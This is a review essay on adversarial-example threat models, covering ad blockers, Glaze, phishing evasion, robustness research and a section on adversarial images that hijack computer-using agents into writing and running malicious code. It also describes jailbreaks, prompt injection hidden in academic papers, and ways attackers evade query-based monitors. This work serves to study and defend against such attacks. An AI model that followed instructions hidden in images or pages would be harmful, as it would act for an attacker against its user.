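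They wrote that the standard threat model fits ad blocking "perfectly". An advertising network has to show a particular advertisement, so it can't keep trying different ones until one gets through, and it doesn't want to disturb the reader. The blocker runs in the reader's browser, so the network can download the model and take its time preparing a white-box attack, while the blocker has to decide almost immediately. Changes of at most 2/255 per colour value, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, got advertisements past two of the classifiers every time.

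The standard threat model fits closely, but not perfectly. One classifier recognised the small AdChoices logo, which marks many advertisements, by shrinking each image and recording which pixels were brighter than average. Small ℓp changes had no effect on it. Tramèr and colleagues instead added up to three transparent rows or columns to the logo. The logo looked the same on the page, and the attack worked every time. It is much like the one-pixel shift, and a proof of robustness within an ℓp ball would not have covered it.

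Publishers also want to detect ad blocker users, which they can do by planting harmless page elements that the blocker mistakes for ads. Tramèr and colleagues made some of these elements nearly uniform blocks that blend into the background. This attack falls outside the standard threat model because the publisher doesn't start from a given image.

The advertisement also probably doesn't have to be indistinguishable from its original, because readers never see the original. It needs to be attractive and have a legible label, so this is closer to a content-preserving attack, although advertisers would presumably object to visible damage.

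Here too, an easier method was available. Facebook was already getting its advertisements past one popular blocker by scrambling the page code behind the word "Sponsored", a change that readers can't see and that requires no machine learning. That method would stop working only if blockers analyzed the page as displayed, as Sentinel was meant to. Tramèr and colleagues were therefore describing the next stage of a contest that was still being fought with simpler methods. Even so, their attack best fits the standard rules among the later candidates, because the attacker has a fixed picture, knows the model and has a good reason to keep the change small.

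### Paintings that image generators cannot copy

Artists have used small changes to pictures to protect their style from being copied. Given a few of an artist's works, someone can fine-tune an image generator (train it a little further) to produce new pictures in the same style. Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago, alters artworks before the artist posts them, so that a generator trained on them learns the wrong style. Its makers had counted more than a million downloads by the time of the first independent tests described below.

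In *Glaze* (2023), Shan and colleagues explain how it works. The tool first makes a copy of the painting x in a different style T, for example turning a charcoal portrait into something like a Van Gogh. It then searches for a small change δ that makes the original resemble this copy in the eyes of the generator:

minimise, over δ, the distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(Ω(x, T)), with the visible change kept below p

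Here Ω is the program that changes the style, and Φ is the part of the generator that turns a picture into a list of features. Both versions have the same subject and layout, so most of the change is in the features that carry style.

This resembles the attacker's problem in the standard threat model, because the artist has a particular painting to protect and wants it to look the same. But the budget p limits LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people, instead of an ℓp norm. The change also affects a model during training, whereas the standard threat model concerns a classifier that is already trained.

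The change can also be visible. More than 92% of the 1,156 artists in the Glaze study thought the changes were small enough not to reduce the value of their art. The University of Chicago's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry* reports that artists are willing to accept large changes because losing control of their style would be devastating.

The biggest difference is who moves first. In the standard threat model, the defender fixes a model and the attacker then designs an input for it. An artist, however, has to publish the altered painting first, and the forger can then choose any training method. Gilmer and colleagues had observed in 2018 that whoever responds to a fixed set of inputs has a large advantage.

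Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured that advantage on Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They imitated ten artists using only protected works, and asked people to compare the results with imitations made from unprotected works. People would prefer each kind about half the time if the protection had no effect, and would almost never prefer the imitation made from protected works if it worked very well.

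The best single method added random noise to each protected picture, then ran it through an existing program for enlarging images. People preferred its results more than 40% of the time for the median artist, against all three tools. A standard training script, with no attempt to get around Glaze, produced imitations that people preferred 30% of the time. Hönig and colleagues calculated that the original Glaze study implied at most 10%. Another of their methods, DiffPure, came from robustness research, where it was developed to defend classifiers by removing adversarial changes from pictures, but here it helped forgers imitate artists.

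The Glaze team updated the tool to resist the noise-and-enlarge attack, but nobody can update the copies of paintings that forgers have already saved. The University of Chicago itself tells artists that Glaze is "not a permanent solution". *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presented a program that finds and removes such protections. According to the University of Cambridge, it recognised pictures altered by Nightshade, a related tool, with 99.98% accuracy.

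Gilmer and colleagues had looked for people with a practical reason to make small changes to particular pictures, and artists protecting their work are an example. This does little to justify the defences that Gilmer and colleagues criticised, because a classifier that resists small ℓp changes does not protect the artist or the public from a forger.

### Pictures that hijack agents

The most recent candidate is an attack on computer-using agents, models that look at screenshots and then click, type or run commands for a user. Misleading an agent with an image can do more damage than causing a wrong label. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) made changes too subtle for people to notice to a single image covering less than 5% of a web page, and redirected agents to the attacker's goal in up to 67% of attempts.

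In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in pictures that an attacker might post on social media or offer as desktop wallpaper. They used almost the same mathematics as the standard threat model, including an ℓ∞ budget, but also required the change to stay inside the patch of the screen that the attacker controls.

Researchers with full access to the model's weights used projected gradient descent to find changes to images that made the agent write out a chosen malicious program. The agent's software then executed it. The altered images also worked with user requests and screen layouts that had not been used in the search.

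The mathematics matches the standard threat model, but the attacker's situation is different. Someone posting a picture can choose which one to post, and Aichberger and colleagues replace a picture if the agent's software would draw a box over it. People scrolling past don't know what the original looked like, so the altered picture only has to seem genuine. The attack therefore belongs to the non-suspicious class, where the attacker has far more freedom than an ℓ∞ ball allows.

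Stealth helps the attacker here, because filters for malicious text will miss instructions hidden in pixels, and people may share the picture without suspecting anything. But it isn't essential, since Aichberger and colleagues cite work in which plain pop-up windows and written instructions also misled agents, and neither requires knowing the model's weights.

Laboratory work has also made the subtle attack a little less hypothetical. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed visual patches on live web pages they controlled and tested five publicly available models in 600 cases. The attack's success rate was 84.5% on their most lenient measure, but only 20.3% of cases went from the screenshot to an executed command. That lower rate might still be enough for an attacker who could post the same picture to thousands of agents.

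## What do real attackers of machine-learning systems do?

The Aichberger and Liu teams hijacked agents under test conditions. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines evidence of what attackers do outside the laboratory. Four of its six authors worked for companies, including Meta and Norton, and had access to systems and logs that academics rarely see. They concluded that attackers mostly get past machine-learning systems with simple tricks, and found little evidence of anyone using computed changes to inputs.

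They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The keyword "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. This is weak evidence, because the database is not a log of security incidents. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), journalists, users and researchers submit the entries, which cover harms as varied as discrimination and misinformation. A scam that gets past a filter unnoticed is unlikely to appear there.

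### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Better evidence came from a security company that sells a detector for phishing pages, which imitate familiar websites to steal passwords. Several image classifiers examine a screenshot of each page for logos, login forms and similar features, and the detector sends pages with uncertain results to human analysts. In July 2022, it examined hundreds of thousands of pages, and 9,174 had uncertain results.

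Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these screenshots, until they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples. The rest had confused the detector only because they looked different from its training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

The phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and stretched the logo on 11. They left out the company's name on 16 pages and the logo on 13. They also misspelt words that a detector might look for, such as "Password", on a few pages. The counts for all the tricks add up to 147, so some pages used more than one. Phishers have used such methods against text-recognition software for decades.

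Apruzzese and colleagues thought these tricks had little in common with computed perturbations, but they said they could not rule out such perturbations and did not count the pages that might contain one. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) later summarized the finding as showing that none of the pages used an existing adversarial attack, which is a stronger claim than the original paper made.

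The sample was also poorly suited to finding computed attacks. It contained only pages that the detector had scored as uncertain, whereas a successful attack would get a page scored as clearly harmless, and no analyst would see it. The researchers also chose their candidates by eye, and the standard attack is designed to be invisible. The study is good evidence that simple tricks work and that phishers use them, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses anything else.

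### Four layers at Facebook

Apruzzese and colleagues also described how Facebook stops spam, which helps explain why computed attacks might be rare. In a typical research paper, a spammer faces one classifier, sees its decision and tries again as often as necessary. At Facebook, the image classifier is the last of four layers. The first three check whether a script or bot is posting, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether its owner behaves like an ordinary user.

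A spammer who fails doesn't learn which layer of Facebook's defenses was responsible. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, show a puzzle that is hard for bots, or wait, and the same post may get a different response the next time. This makes it hard for an attacker to submit many slightly different pictures and learn from the responses.

Spammers also earn very little from each post, so they have to post a lot, which exposes them to the first three layers. This reasoning is weaker for an attacker who gains a lot from a single post. Apruzzese and colleagues also give no figures for how much each layer stops.

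### What experts do in a contest

In a 2021 competition, contestants received ten phishing pages and had to get them past seven detectors by changing the underlying code. The pages had to look the same, so contestants could change essentially no pixels. Four teams got every page past every detector.

| Place | Queries to the detectors | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (two people) | 320 | 42 |
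| 2nd | 343 | 41 |
| 3rd (one person) | 608 | 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | 42 |

Researchers often measure how much effort an attack takes by counting its queries. The winners made the fewest queries, but they finished a month after the person in third place. The team in fourth place made about 30 times as many queries as the winners, probably with a program that needed little human effort. A criminal might well prefer the third-place attack because it was faster, or the fourth-place attack because it took less work.

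The winners, from the security company Kaspersky, considered querying the detectors to build a copy and then attacking the copy. They decided this would take too many queries and relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. But the contest ranked tied teams higher if they had made fewer queries, so its rules favoured expertise over computation.

A 2020 malware contest is less open to that objection. Contestants had to disguise 50 malicious programs without breaking them. The winners embedded the malicious code in other programs and evaded every detector, including one that had stopped 77% of the malware submitted in the contest. They said known, simple techniques had been enough.

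Academic papers studied rather different situations. Apruzzese and colleagues read all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks, 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks, 63% used images and 27% did not mention costs. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and only 20% experimented on a real machine-learning system. We would expect papers at security conferences to pay more attention to real attackers than machine-learning papers generally do.

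### What practitioners have seen

Surveys mostly find that people who build machine-learning systems worry little about attacks. In a 2020 survey cited by Apruzzese and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues asked 28 companies about attacks on machine learning. Most did not know how to respond, and their main worry was poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data. In 2021, many developers told Boenisch and colleagues that they had never thought about securing their models. Bieringer and colleagues concluded in 2022 that most of the developers they interviewed did not understand the subject well enough to secure a system.

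Low concern may reflect ignorance as much as safety, so practitioners' experiences are more useful evidence. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners about theirs in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. About 17% said someone had circumvented one of their AI systems, but many of the incidents they described were ordinary security problems, such as data breaches.

Three respondents described evasion. One case involved job applicants who sent spam to improve their chances, and the other two involved image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, which the respondents doubted were intentional. Two more respondents described poisoning. In one case, workers labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Elsewhere in the survey, a respondent had seen users try out different comments to learn what a spam filter would block,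 then share the results. These users were carrying out by hand the kind of query attack that researchers automate.

A follow-up, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), examined whether attackers could get the access that research papers assume. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had both the model and the ability to submit inputs, which a white-box attack requires. In total, 34.6% reported that outsiders could submit inputs, with or without the model. Another 36.5% said that outsiders could make no queries.

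They also compared the number of queries that practitioners allowed with the number that attacks needed. Of eleven papers on black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs, eight described attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of practitioners set a limit in that range. The mismatch is less serious than it sounds, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more, and about 24% of practitioners reported systems that allow more than 1,000.

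Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assume too capable an attacker, but that all six kinds of attack they examined were possible somewhere. Their survey covers only the access that practitioners know about, so systems may be more exposed than it shows. For example, Sun and colleagues found in 2021 that 41% of the machine-learning mobile apps they studied did not protect their models at all. Anyone who extracts a model from such an app can attack it with full knowledge of the model.

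Newer surveys add little. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a security background were more concerned about attacks. A machine-learning background made no detectable difference, but with only 12 people, even a large difference could easily go undetected.

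### How common would attacks have to be?

Goodfellow had argued in 2018 that the accuracy worth giving up for robustness depends on how often attackers are present. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, work out the break-even point. They assume that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds and that a robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on others. If a successful attack costs as much as any other mistake, the robust model is worth having when

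z < A × p

where A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and z is the accuracy lost by making the model robust. With an ordinary model that is 95% accurate and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate.

The best real models fall well short of the second assumption. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary classifier scores 99.5%, while the best robust one scores 93.7%, falling to 73.7% under attack. At those scores, attacks would have to make up about 7% of inputs before the robust model made fewer mistakes overall. If a successful attack did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold would fall to about 0.08%, or one input in 1,300. Neither calculation includes the extra cost of training the robust model.

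Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need robust models, though they accept that attacks can cost far more than ordinary errors. For example, someone who is given a loan by mistake may still repay it, while a fraudster will move the money where the lender can't recover it.

### The access that attack papers assume

Eykholt and colleagues argue that papers on attacks give the attacker too much access and ignore the system around the model. Their main example is a 2023 paper by Xu and colleagues about a model that examines a hospital's logs and flags suspicious access to patients' records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who wants to view a particular record without being noticed and opens other records as cover. The attacker knows the model's weights and either all of the access log or an accurate part of it.

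Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get hold of a model that the hospital's IT staff look after. The attacker would also have difficulty learning enough of the log. It records 82,498 accesses in an average week, and in the version with partial knowledge the attacker knows 30% of them, about 24,700. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of 140. This estimate counts one access per patient and leaves out anything the attacker learns from colleagues, but even ten times as many would leave the attacker more than 23,000 short. An IT employee might have the necessary access, but could then probably bypass the detector.

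They also examined four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In three, security researchers found or tested a weakness. One group noticed that the email-security company Proofpoint included its model's scores in email headers. They sent many emails, collected the scores and used them to train a copy of the model. They then attacked the copy and used the results to get past the original. Computed attacks can therefore work on commercial products, at least when the product reveals its scores.

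Only the fourth case involved criminals. In 2018 two fraudsters in China used photographs and a deepfake app to make moving faces, then fed them to a facial-recognition system through a phone modified to bypass its camera. They used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices. Eykholt and colleagues count this as real evasion but describe it as closer to brute force.

### How visible is an attack in preparation?

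An attacker who lacks a copy of the model usually has to send it many similar inputs. Eykholt and colleagues measured how easily a defender could notice such queries. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with adversarial training, and attacked each using 100 pictures it had classified correctly. They used projected gradient descent and Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and checks the model's scores.

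They then added Blacklight, a detector that compares each new input with the previous 50 and raises an alarm if two are too similar.

| Attack | Training of the model | Average queries needed without a detector | Successes before detection, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Ordinary | 7 | 41 |
| Gradient descent | Adversarial | 21 | 7 |
| Square Attack | Ordinary | 63 | 24 |
| Square Attack | Adversarial | 72 | 13 |

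Adversarial training made the detector much more effective because attackers needed more queries, which gave the detector more chances to catch them. Robust models and monitoring can therefore support each other, although researchers sometimes present them as alternatives.

The query counts may be too low for the robust model. Without a detector, both attacks eventually succeeded on every picture, but in a separate test the same model still classified 81% of pictures correctly under Square Attack. The repeated attempts probably changed the pictures more than the usual budget allows. An attacker who stayed within that budget would need more queries and be easier to notice.

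Attackers can also hide their queries among harmless ones. Against the robust model, sending 35 rounds of harmless pictures between attempts raised the success rate to 25% for gradient descent and 23% for Square Attack. With more than 35 rounds, the attacker almost always succeeded, because the detector no longer had the earlier attempts stored. The defender can store more queries, which forces the attacker to send more harmless ones.

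An attacker could instead spread the queries over several accounts. To catch this, the detector would have to compare inputs from different users, which risks false alarms. Eykholt and colleagues ran Blacklight on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands, and got no false alarms. But real users sometimes upload the same photograph twice or send several frames of one video, and we can't tell from these tests how often that would cause a false alarm.

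The experiment's main weakness is that an attacker with a copy of the model can prepare an attack without sending the defender any queries. The results for gradient descent therefore apply only if the attacker has to compute gradients through the defender's service, which Eykholt and colleagues consider highly unlikely. They also acknowledge that an attacker could send ordinary-looking queries, train a copy of the model on the answers, and attack the copy. Monitoring therefore works best against an attacker who has to experiment on the real system.

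### Missing evidence and future attackers

There are several replies to the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues offer one in their own conclusion, writing that perhaps attackers do, "but we cannot prove it yet!" Analysts can't reliably tell from an input whether someone computed it or guessed. Incidents are also poorly reported. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), written with staff from Microsoft, IBM and Germany's federal office for information security, found that there were still no practical standards for collecting AI security incidents.

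Attackers may also be using simple methods only because those methods still work. If detectors learn to handle blurred logos and misspelt passwords, phishers will turn to the next easiest trick, which may eventually be a computed adversarial example. In a 2022 exchange on Twitter, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the main effort in such an attack lay in building a tool that could produce many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark, rather than in the optimisation. He saw little reason to prioritise adversarial examples when so many simpler attacks already got through. Biggio replied that research on them makes attacks harder and shows how little models learn of what people expect them to learn.

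Artists' experience with Glaze suggests how quickly adversarial examples can become easy to make. Artists don't need to know what a gradient is to protect their paintings with it, and a criminal with a similarly convenient tool wouldn't either.

Security engineers also usually prepare for attackers more capable than those they have met, because a system may be in use for years. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this as a reason for researchers to study attackers with perfect knowledge, but not for companies to spend money defending against them first. Forecasts of such attackers have a mixed record. In 2020 the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Nothing in the surveys or case studies from 2022 suggests a figure close to that.

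### Language models and their attackers

With language models, the field undoubtedly has real attackers. An early sign came in 2016, when Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and users taught it to post abuse within a day. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people began sharing jailbreaks online, which often asked the model to play a character without rules. People also use prompt injection outside the laboratory. In 2025, journalists found academic papers in which the authors had hidden instructions telling any AI reviewer to be favourable.

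People who attack language models have many advantages that the phisher and the hospital nurse lacked. Anyone can type into a public chatbot, read its full answer and try again. Jailbreakers don't have to hide the attack from a human observer, because they are the users. Someone who plants instructions in a web page or email has a reason to hide them from readers, but white text on a white background is often enough. Neither kind of attacker has to start from a given input and stay close to it, so their attacks fall outside the standard threat model.

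Most people who jailbreak language models don't need gradients. Some jailbreaks use computed suffixes, but a persuasive paragraph in plain English can also work. The title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", therefore still describes many attackers, although its evidence that companies had little to fear from attacks on the model itself is less convincing now.

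Eykholt and colleagues describe jailbreaks and prompt injection as the new form of evasion. They compare safety training to adversarial training, since developers add example attacks to the training data, each paired with the response they want. They also cite a simple jailbreak that got past a Meta safety classifier. Companies that could once treat evasion as a low priority now face it from their own users.

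## Was small-perturbation robustness worth studying without a real attacker?

Supporters of research on small changes accept much of the criticism. Mangal and colleagues concede that its practical impact is unclear, since companies deploy vulnerable models anyway and few use certified defences. They also acknowledge the complaint that the standard threat model both underestimates and overestimates real attackers. It forbids larger changes, but it lets the attacker set every pixel value exactly, which many attackers can't do. They still think the work is worthwhile, partly because they see resistance to small changes as a minimal requirement for any model used where security matters.

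### A minimum requirement

The argument relies on nested sets. Let S be all the pictures within a small distance of an original, and let T be all the pictures that a freer attacker could submit. If S lies inside T, the freer attacker can also use any picture in S that fools the model. Write A(S) for the share of test pictures that the model gets right whatever the attacker picks from S, and A(T) for the same share with T. Then

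A(T) ≤ A(S)

The best CIFAR-10 model scores 73.7% against small changes, so it can score at most 73.7% against an attacker allowed to make any change that leaves the picture recognisable. Carlini and colleagues thought the same reasoning "almost certainly" held for realistic attackers. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on language-model security, likewise calls resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

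The inequality gives an upper bound on A(T) but no lower bound. The digit classifier by Mądry and colleagues scored zero when Gilmer and colleagues altered the background, although nobody had yet broken it within its ℓ∞ budget. Suppose a model can be fooled on all 100 pictures in a test set, either by small changes or by drawing lines across them. A defence may reduce the number fooled by small changes to 26 while lines still fool the model on all 100. A secure model would eventually have to resist small changes, but that resistance may protect nobody until the defence also covers the lines.

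The argument fails if the small perturbations researchers study include changes a real attacker can't make. A pirate who re-films a boxing match from a television can crop the picture but can't choose exact pixel values, so a model's weakness to precisely computed changes may never help that pirate.

Mangal and colleagues reply that the methods can extend to other attacks even where the robustness doesn't. Rotating a picture by a few degrees can take it far outside the ℓp ball, but the angle alone describes the change, so researchers can limit the angle instead of the pixel changes and reuse much of the mathematics. Mangal and colleagues add that nobody can formally define, in general, when two pictures look alike. A second network could judge the similarity, but an attacker might then fool both networks. These are good reasons to start with the ℓp ball, but weaker reasons to write thousands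 of papers about it.

Even a proof of robustness within the ball can mislead its users. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a critique of certified defences, warns that today's guarantees may offer "security theater". Suppose a model calls a picture a dog and certifies that no change of up to 0.5 would alter that answer. If the attacker can change a picture by at most 0.5, the original lies inside the certified ball, so the model would have called it a dog too and the attack achieved nothing. But if the attacker changed a picture of a cat by 2, the original may lie outside the ball, and the model has certified the attacker's answer.

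Mangal and colleagues prove the first case, and Cullen and colleagues stress the second. The two results are compatible, and the certificate's value depends on whether real attackers respect the limit. Cullen and colleagues also point out that attackers can use certificates to rule out places to search for a successful change, so they want only trusted users to see the certificates.

### Accidents instead of attackers

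The worst-case argument needs no attacker at all. If a determined adversary can't make a system fail, the reasoning goes, bad luck won't either.

The inference is valid only for accidents that stay inside the set the adversary searched. Mild camera noise can already fall outside it. Suppose noise shifts each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture at random, typically by 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 2.5 steps out of 255. The total ℓ2 distance is about

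0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.55

which exceeds a common test budget of 0.5. A model with a proof for that budget may well handle the noisy picture, but the proof doesn't say so. Fog, rotation and an unfamiliar camera angle usually move a picture much further.

Mangal and colleagues show that an adversary who stays within the budget can't push a model's accuracy below its certified accuracy. Their theorem assumes that pictures with different correct labels lie at least twice the budget apart. It also assumes that the original inputs come from the same source as the test pictures, so a driving model certified on pictures of dry roads has no guarantee for snow.

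Defending against the worst case can also reduce ordinary accuracy, which is worthwhile only if the worst case is damaging enough. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, while an attacker chooses changes whose effects add up, so a model can fail badly against an attacker and still cope with nearly all the noise it meets. Gilmer et al. (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors on attacked images and errors on noisy ones have the same underlying cause. They propose measuring defences by their error rate on noisy images, which is much easier to compute than the worst case and is a more direct test for someone worried about noise.

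### What networks rely on

The scientific case has the best single piece of evidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked whether adversarial examples exploit faults in a network or real patterns in its training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to average zero over the data. With two classes, y is +1 for one, say cats, and −1 for the other, say dogs. The feature is useful if

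average of y × f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture. Suppose a feature averages +0.3 on cats and −0.3 on dogs. It helps to tell them apart, but if a small change can shift it by 0.5, the attacker can bring the average for cats down to −0.2. The feature then points to the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues call such features non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using them, because it rewards anything that predicts the label.

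In one experiment they tried to remove these features from CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they started with an unrelated picture and altered it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it much as it did to the training picture. They gave the altered picture the training picture's label, then used standard training to train a new network on the altered pictures. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one.

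| How the network learned | Unaltered test pictures | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

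The third network was trained without any attacks, yet it resisted many of them, so its robustness had to come from the training pictures. It also made about three times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the first network, which fits the idea that fragile features carry useful information.

In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network would give it a wrong label, then recorded that label as the correct one. In the harder version, the wrong label was always the next class on the list, so a person would see cats labelled as deer and deer labelled as dogs. They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal pictures with their proper labels.

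A network that had learned the visible shapes would call real cats deer and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, where guessing would give 10%. When the wrong labels were random, the score rose to 63.3%. On a simplified ImageNet with nine classes, the score was 64.4%, or 87.9% with random wrong labels. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the new class.

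This may also explain why an attack on one network often works on another, as Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013. Networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures, and the designs that learned most from them tended to be the easiest to fool with attacks computed on the original network.

The experiments didn't need a real attacker, but they did need a strict limit on visible change. With larger changes, a simulated attacker could have painted a deer over the cat, and the result would have been unremarkable.

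### Features, bugs or both

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test the claim and published the results in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). Preetum Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh, both sceptical at first, rebuilt the experiment with mislabelled pictures and got it to work. Goh checked whether the small changes had also added robust features. Such features explained a little of the result with random labels, but Goh found no sign of them in the harder version of the experiment. Eric Wallace showed that networks can also learn from other wrongly labelled data, such as another model's ordinary mistakes, so the effect is not limited to attacks.

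*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) posed the most serious challenge. Nakkiran computed input changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained separately on the same task, still gave the right answer. The attack worked on its target 98.6% of the time but produced the same wrong label in a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard projected gradient descent.

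Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment with these changes. The new network scored only 2.5% on the proper labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so it had learned the visible shapes. These attacks evidently exploited quirks of one network. An ℓ∞ version of the experiment gave 23.7% on the proper labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, even with the standard attack. In that setting, fragile features helped the network, but visible ones mattered more.

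A second example used data with no fragile features. Nakkiran generated pictures that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network trained until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, failed on almost every test picture after changes of 0.01. Stopping training early produced a robust network.

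Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant to rule out bugs. They argued that fixing bugs would not be enough, because a network can be vulnerable through features that predict the label. They also denied that the data alone is responsible for the vulnerability, since some network designs may pick up features that others miss.

That narrower claim has held up better than the paper's title. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile features are entangled with robust ones, and may be easier for people to interpret than the attacks suggest. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. Seven years later, researchers are still working out how much of the vulnerability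 comes from each.

### Does the robustness carry over?

Mangal and colleagues list many other benefits of ℓp robustness, including resistance to other attacks, better handling of unfamiliar data, and explanations that people find easier to follow. They cite studies for these benefits but do not test them. In one example, some vision models were more accurate on pictures where small changes couldn't alter the answer. That may show that robustness helps, but the same correlation would appear if some pictures were easier to classify.

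The evidence is mixed on whether ℓp robustness protects against other attacks. Two studies cited by Mangal and colleagues found that it gave some protection against changes outside the ℓp ball. But Sharma and Chen, cited by Gilmer and colleagues, found that a digit classifier Mądry and colleagues had trained for ℓ∞ robustness failed against small changes measured in other ways.

Making a classifier more robust to one kind of change can make it less robust to another. In one comparison, adversarial training improved a classifier's resistance to fine-grained disturbances but cut its accuracy on pictures with artificial fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. That is a serious loss for a system meant to work outdoors, and much larger than the four or five points lost on ordinary pictures in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues.

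The results on human-like features are more encouraging. Style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the manner of a painting, worked well with an older network called VGG but poorly with newer ones. In the Distill discussion, Reiichiro Nakano found that a newer network could do it after adversarial training, with results that looked better to people. Engstrom and colleagues then measured how much small changes to a picture disturbed each layer of several networks. VGG's early layers were almost as stable as those of the adversarially trained network, and the more stable layers gave better style transfer, though neither network had been trained for it.

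Ilyas and colleagues (2019) analyzed a simplified model that suggests why the benefits are uneven. For two overlapping clouds of data points, they proved that adversarial training blends the distances natural to the data with the distance used to limit the attacker. The network becomes less sensitive to changes that are small under the chosen norm. Where that norm agrees with human judgment, the network should become more human-like. But ℓp distance and human judgment often disagree. For example, shifting a picture by one pixel can be a large change in ℓp distance even though people barely notice it. There is therefore no reason to expect the same benefit everywhere.

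### Different aims need different measures

Critics of the defence papers had already accepted that small changes might be worth studying for reasons other than security. Gilmer and colleagues objected to using one score for every purpose. They noted that many papers on adversarial examples without a security motive had reported no robustness score. The mislabelling experiment fits that description, since its main result is accuracy on ordinary pictures.

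For models meant to handle many kinds of harmless change, Gilmer and colleagues suggested training on some kinds, such as rotation or added noise, and testing on unseen kinds to see whether the robustness carries over. A high score inside one ℓp ball can't show that, and they judged that the best solutions to this toy problem had mostly improved the score directly without improving robustness elsewhere. They admitted that their test would not replace a search by an intelligent attacker, because it measures typical performance and could miss a rare, damaging failure.

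Carlini and colleagues defended the narrow problem because they held that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Other researchers can try to break a claim of robustness to small changes in a stated norm, but a claim of general robustness may be too vague to refute. Rando and colleagues also favour well-defined problems, but want each paper to state whether it aims at real security or scientific understanding, and reviewers to judge it by that aim. By that standard, a defence paper that raised robust accuracy by two points would still have to explain whom the defence protected or what the result showed about networks.

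## Did faulty evaluation hold the field back?

Many of the gains in robust accuracy reported in published papers were not real. From 2017 on, a few groups of researchers, most of which included Nicholas Carlini, attacked published defences again, and most of the defences failed.

### Three rounds of re-tests

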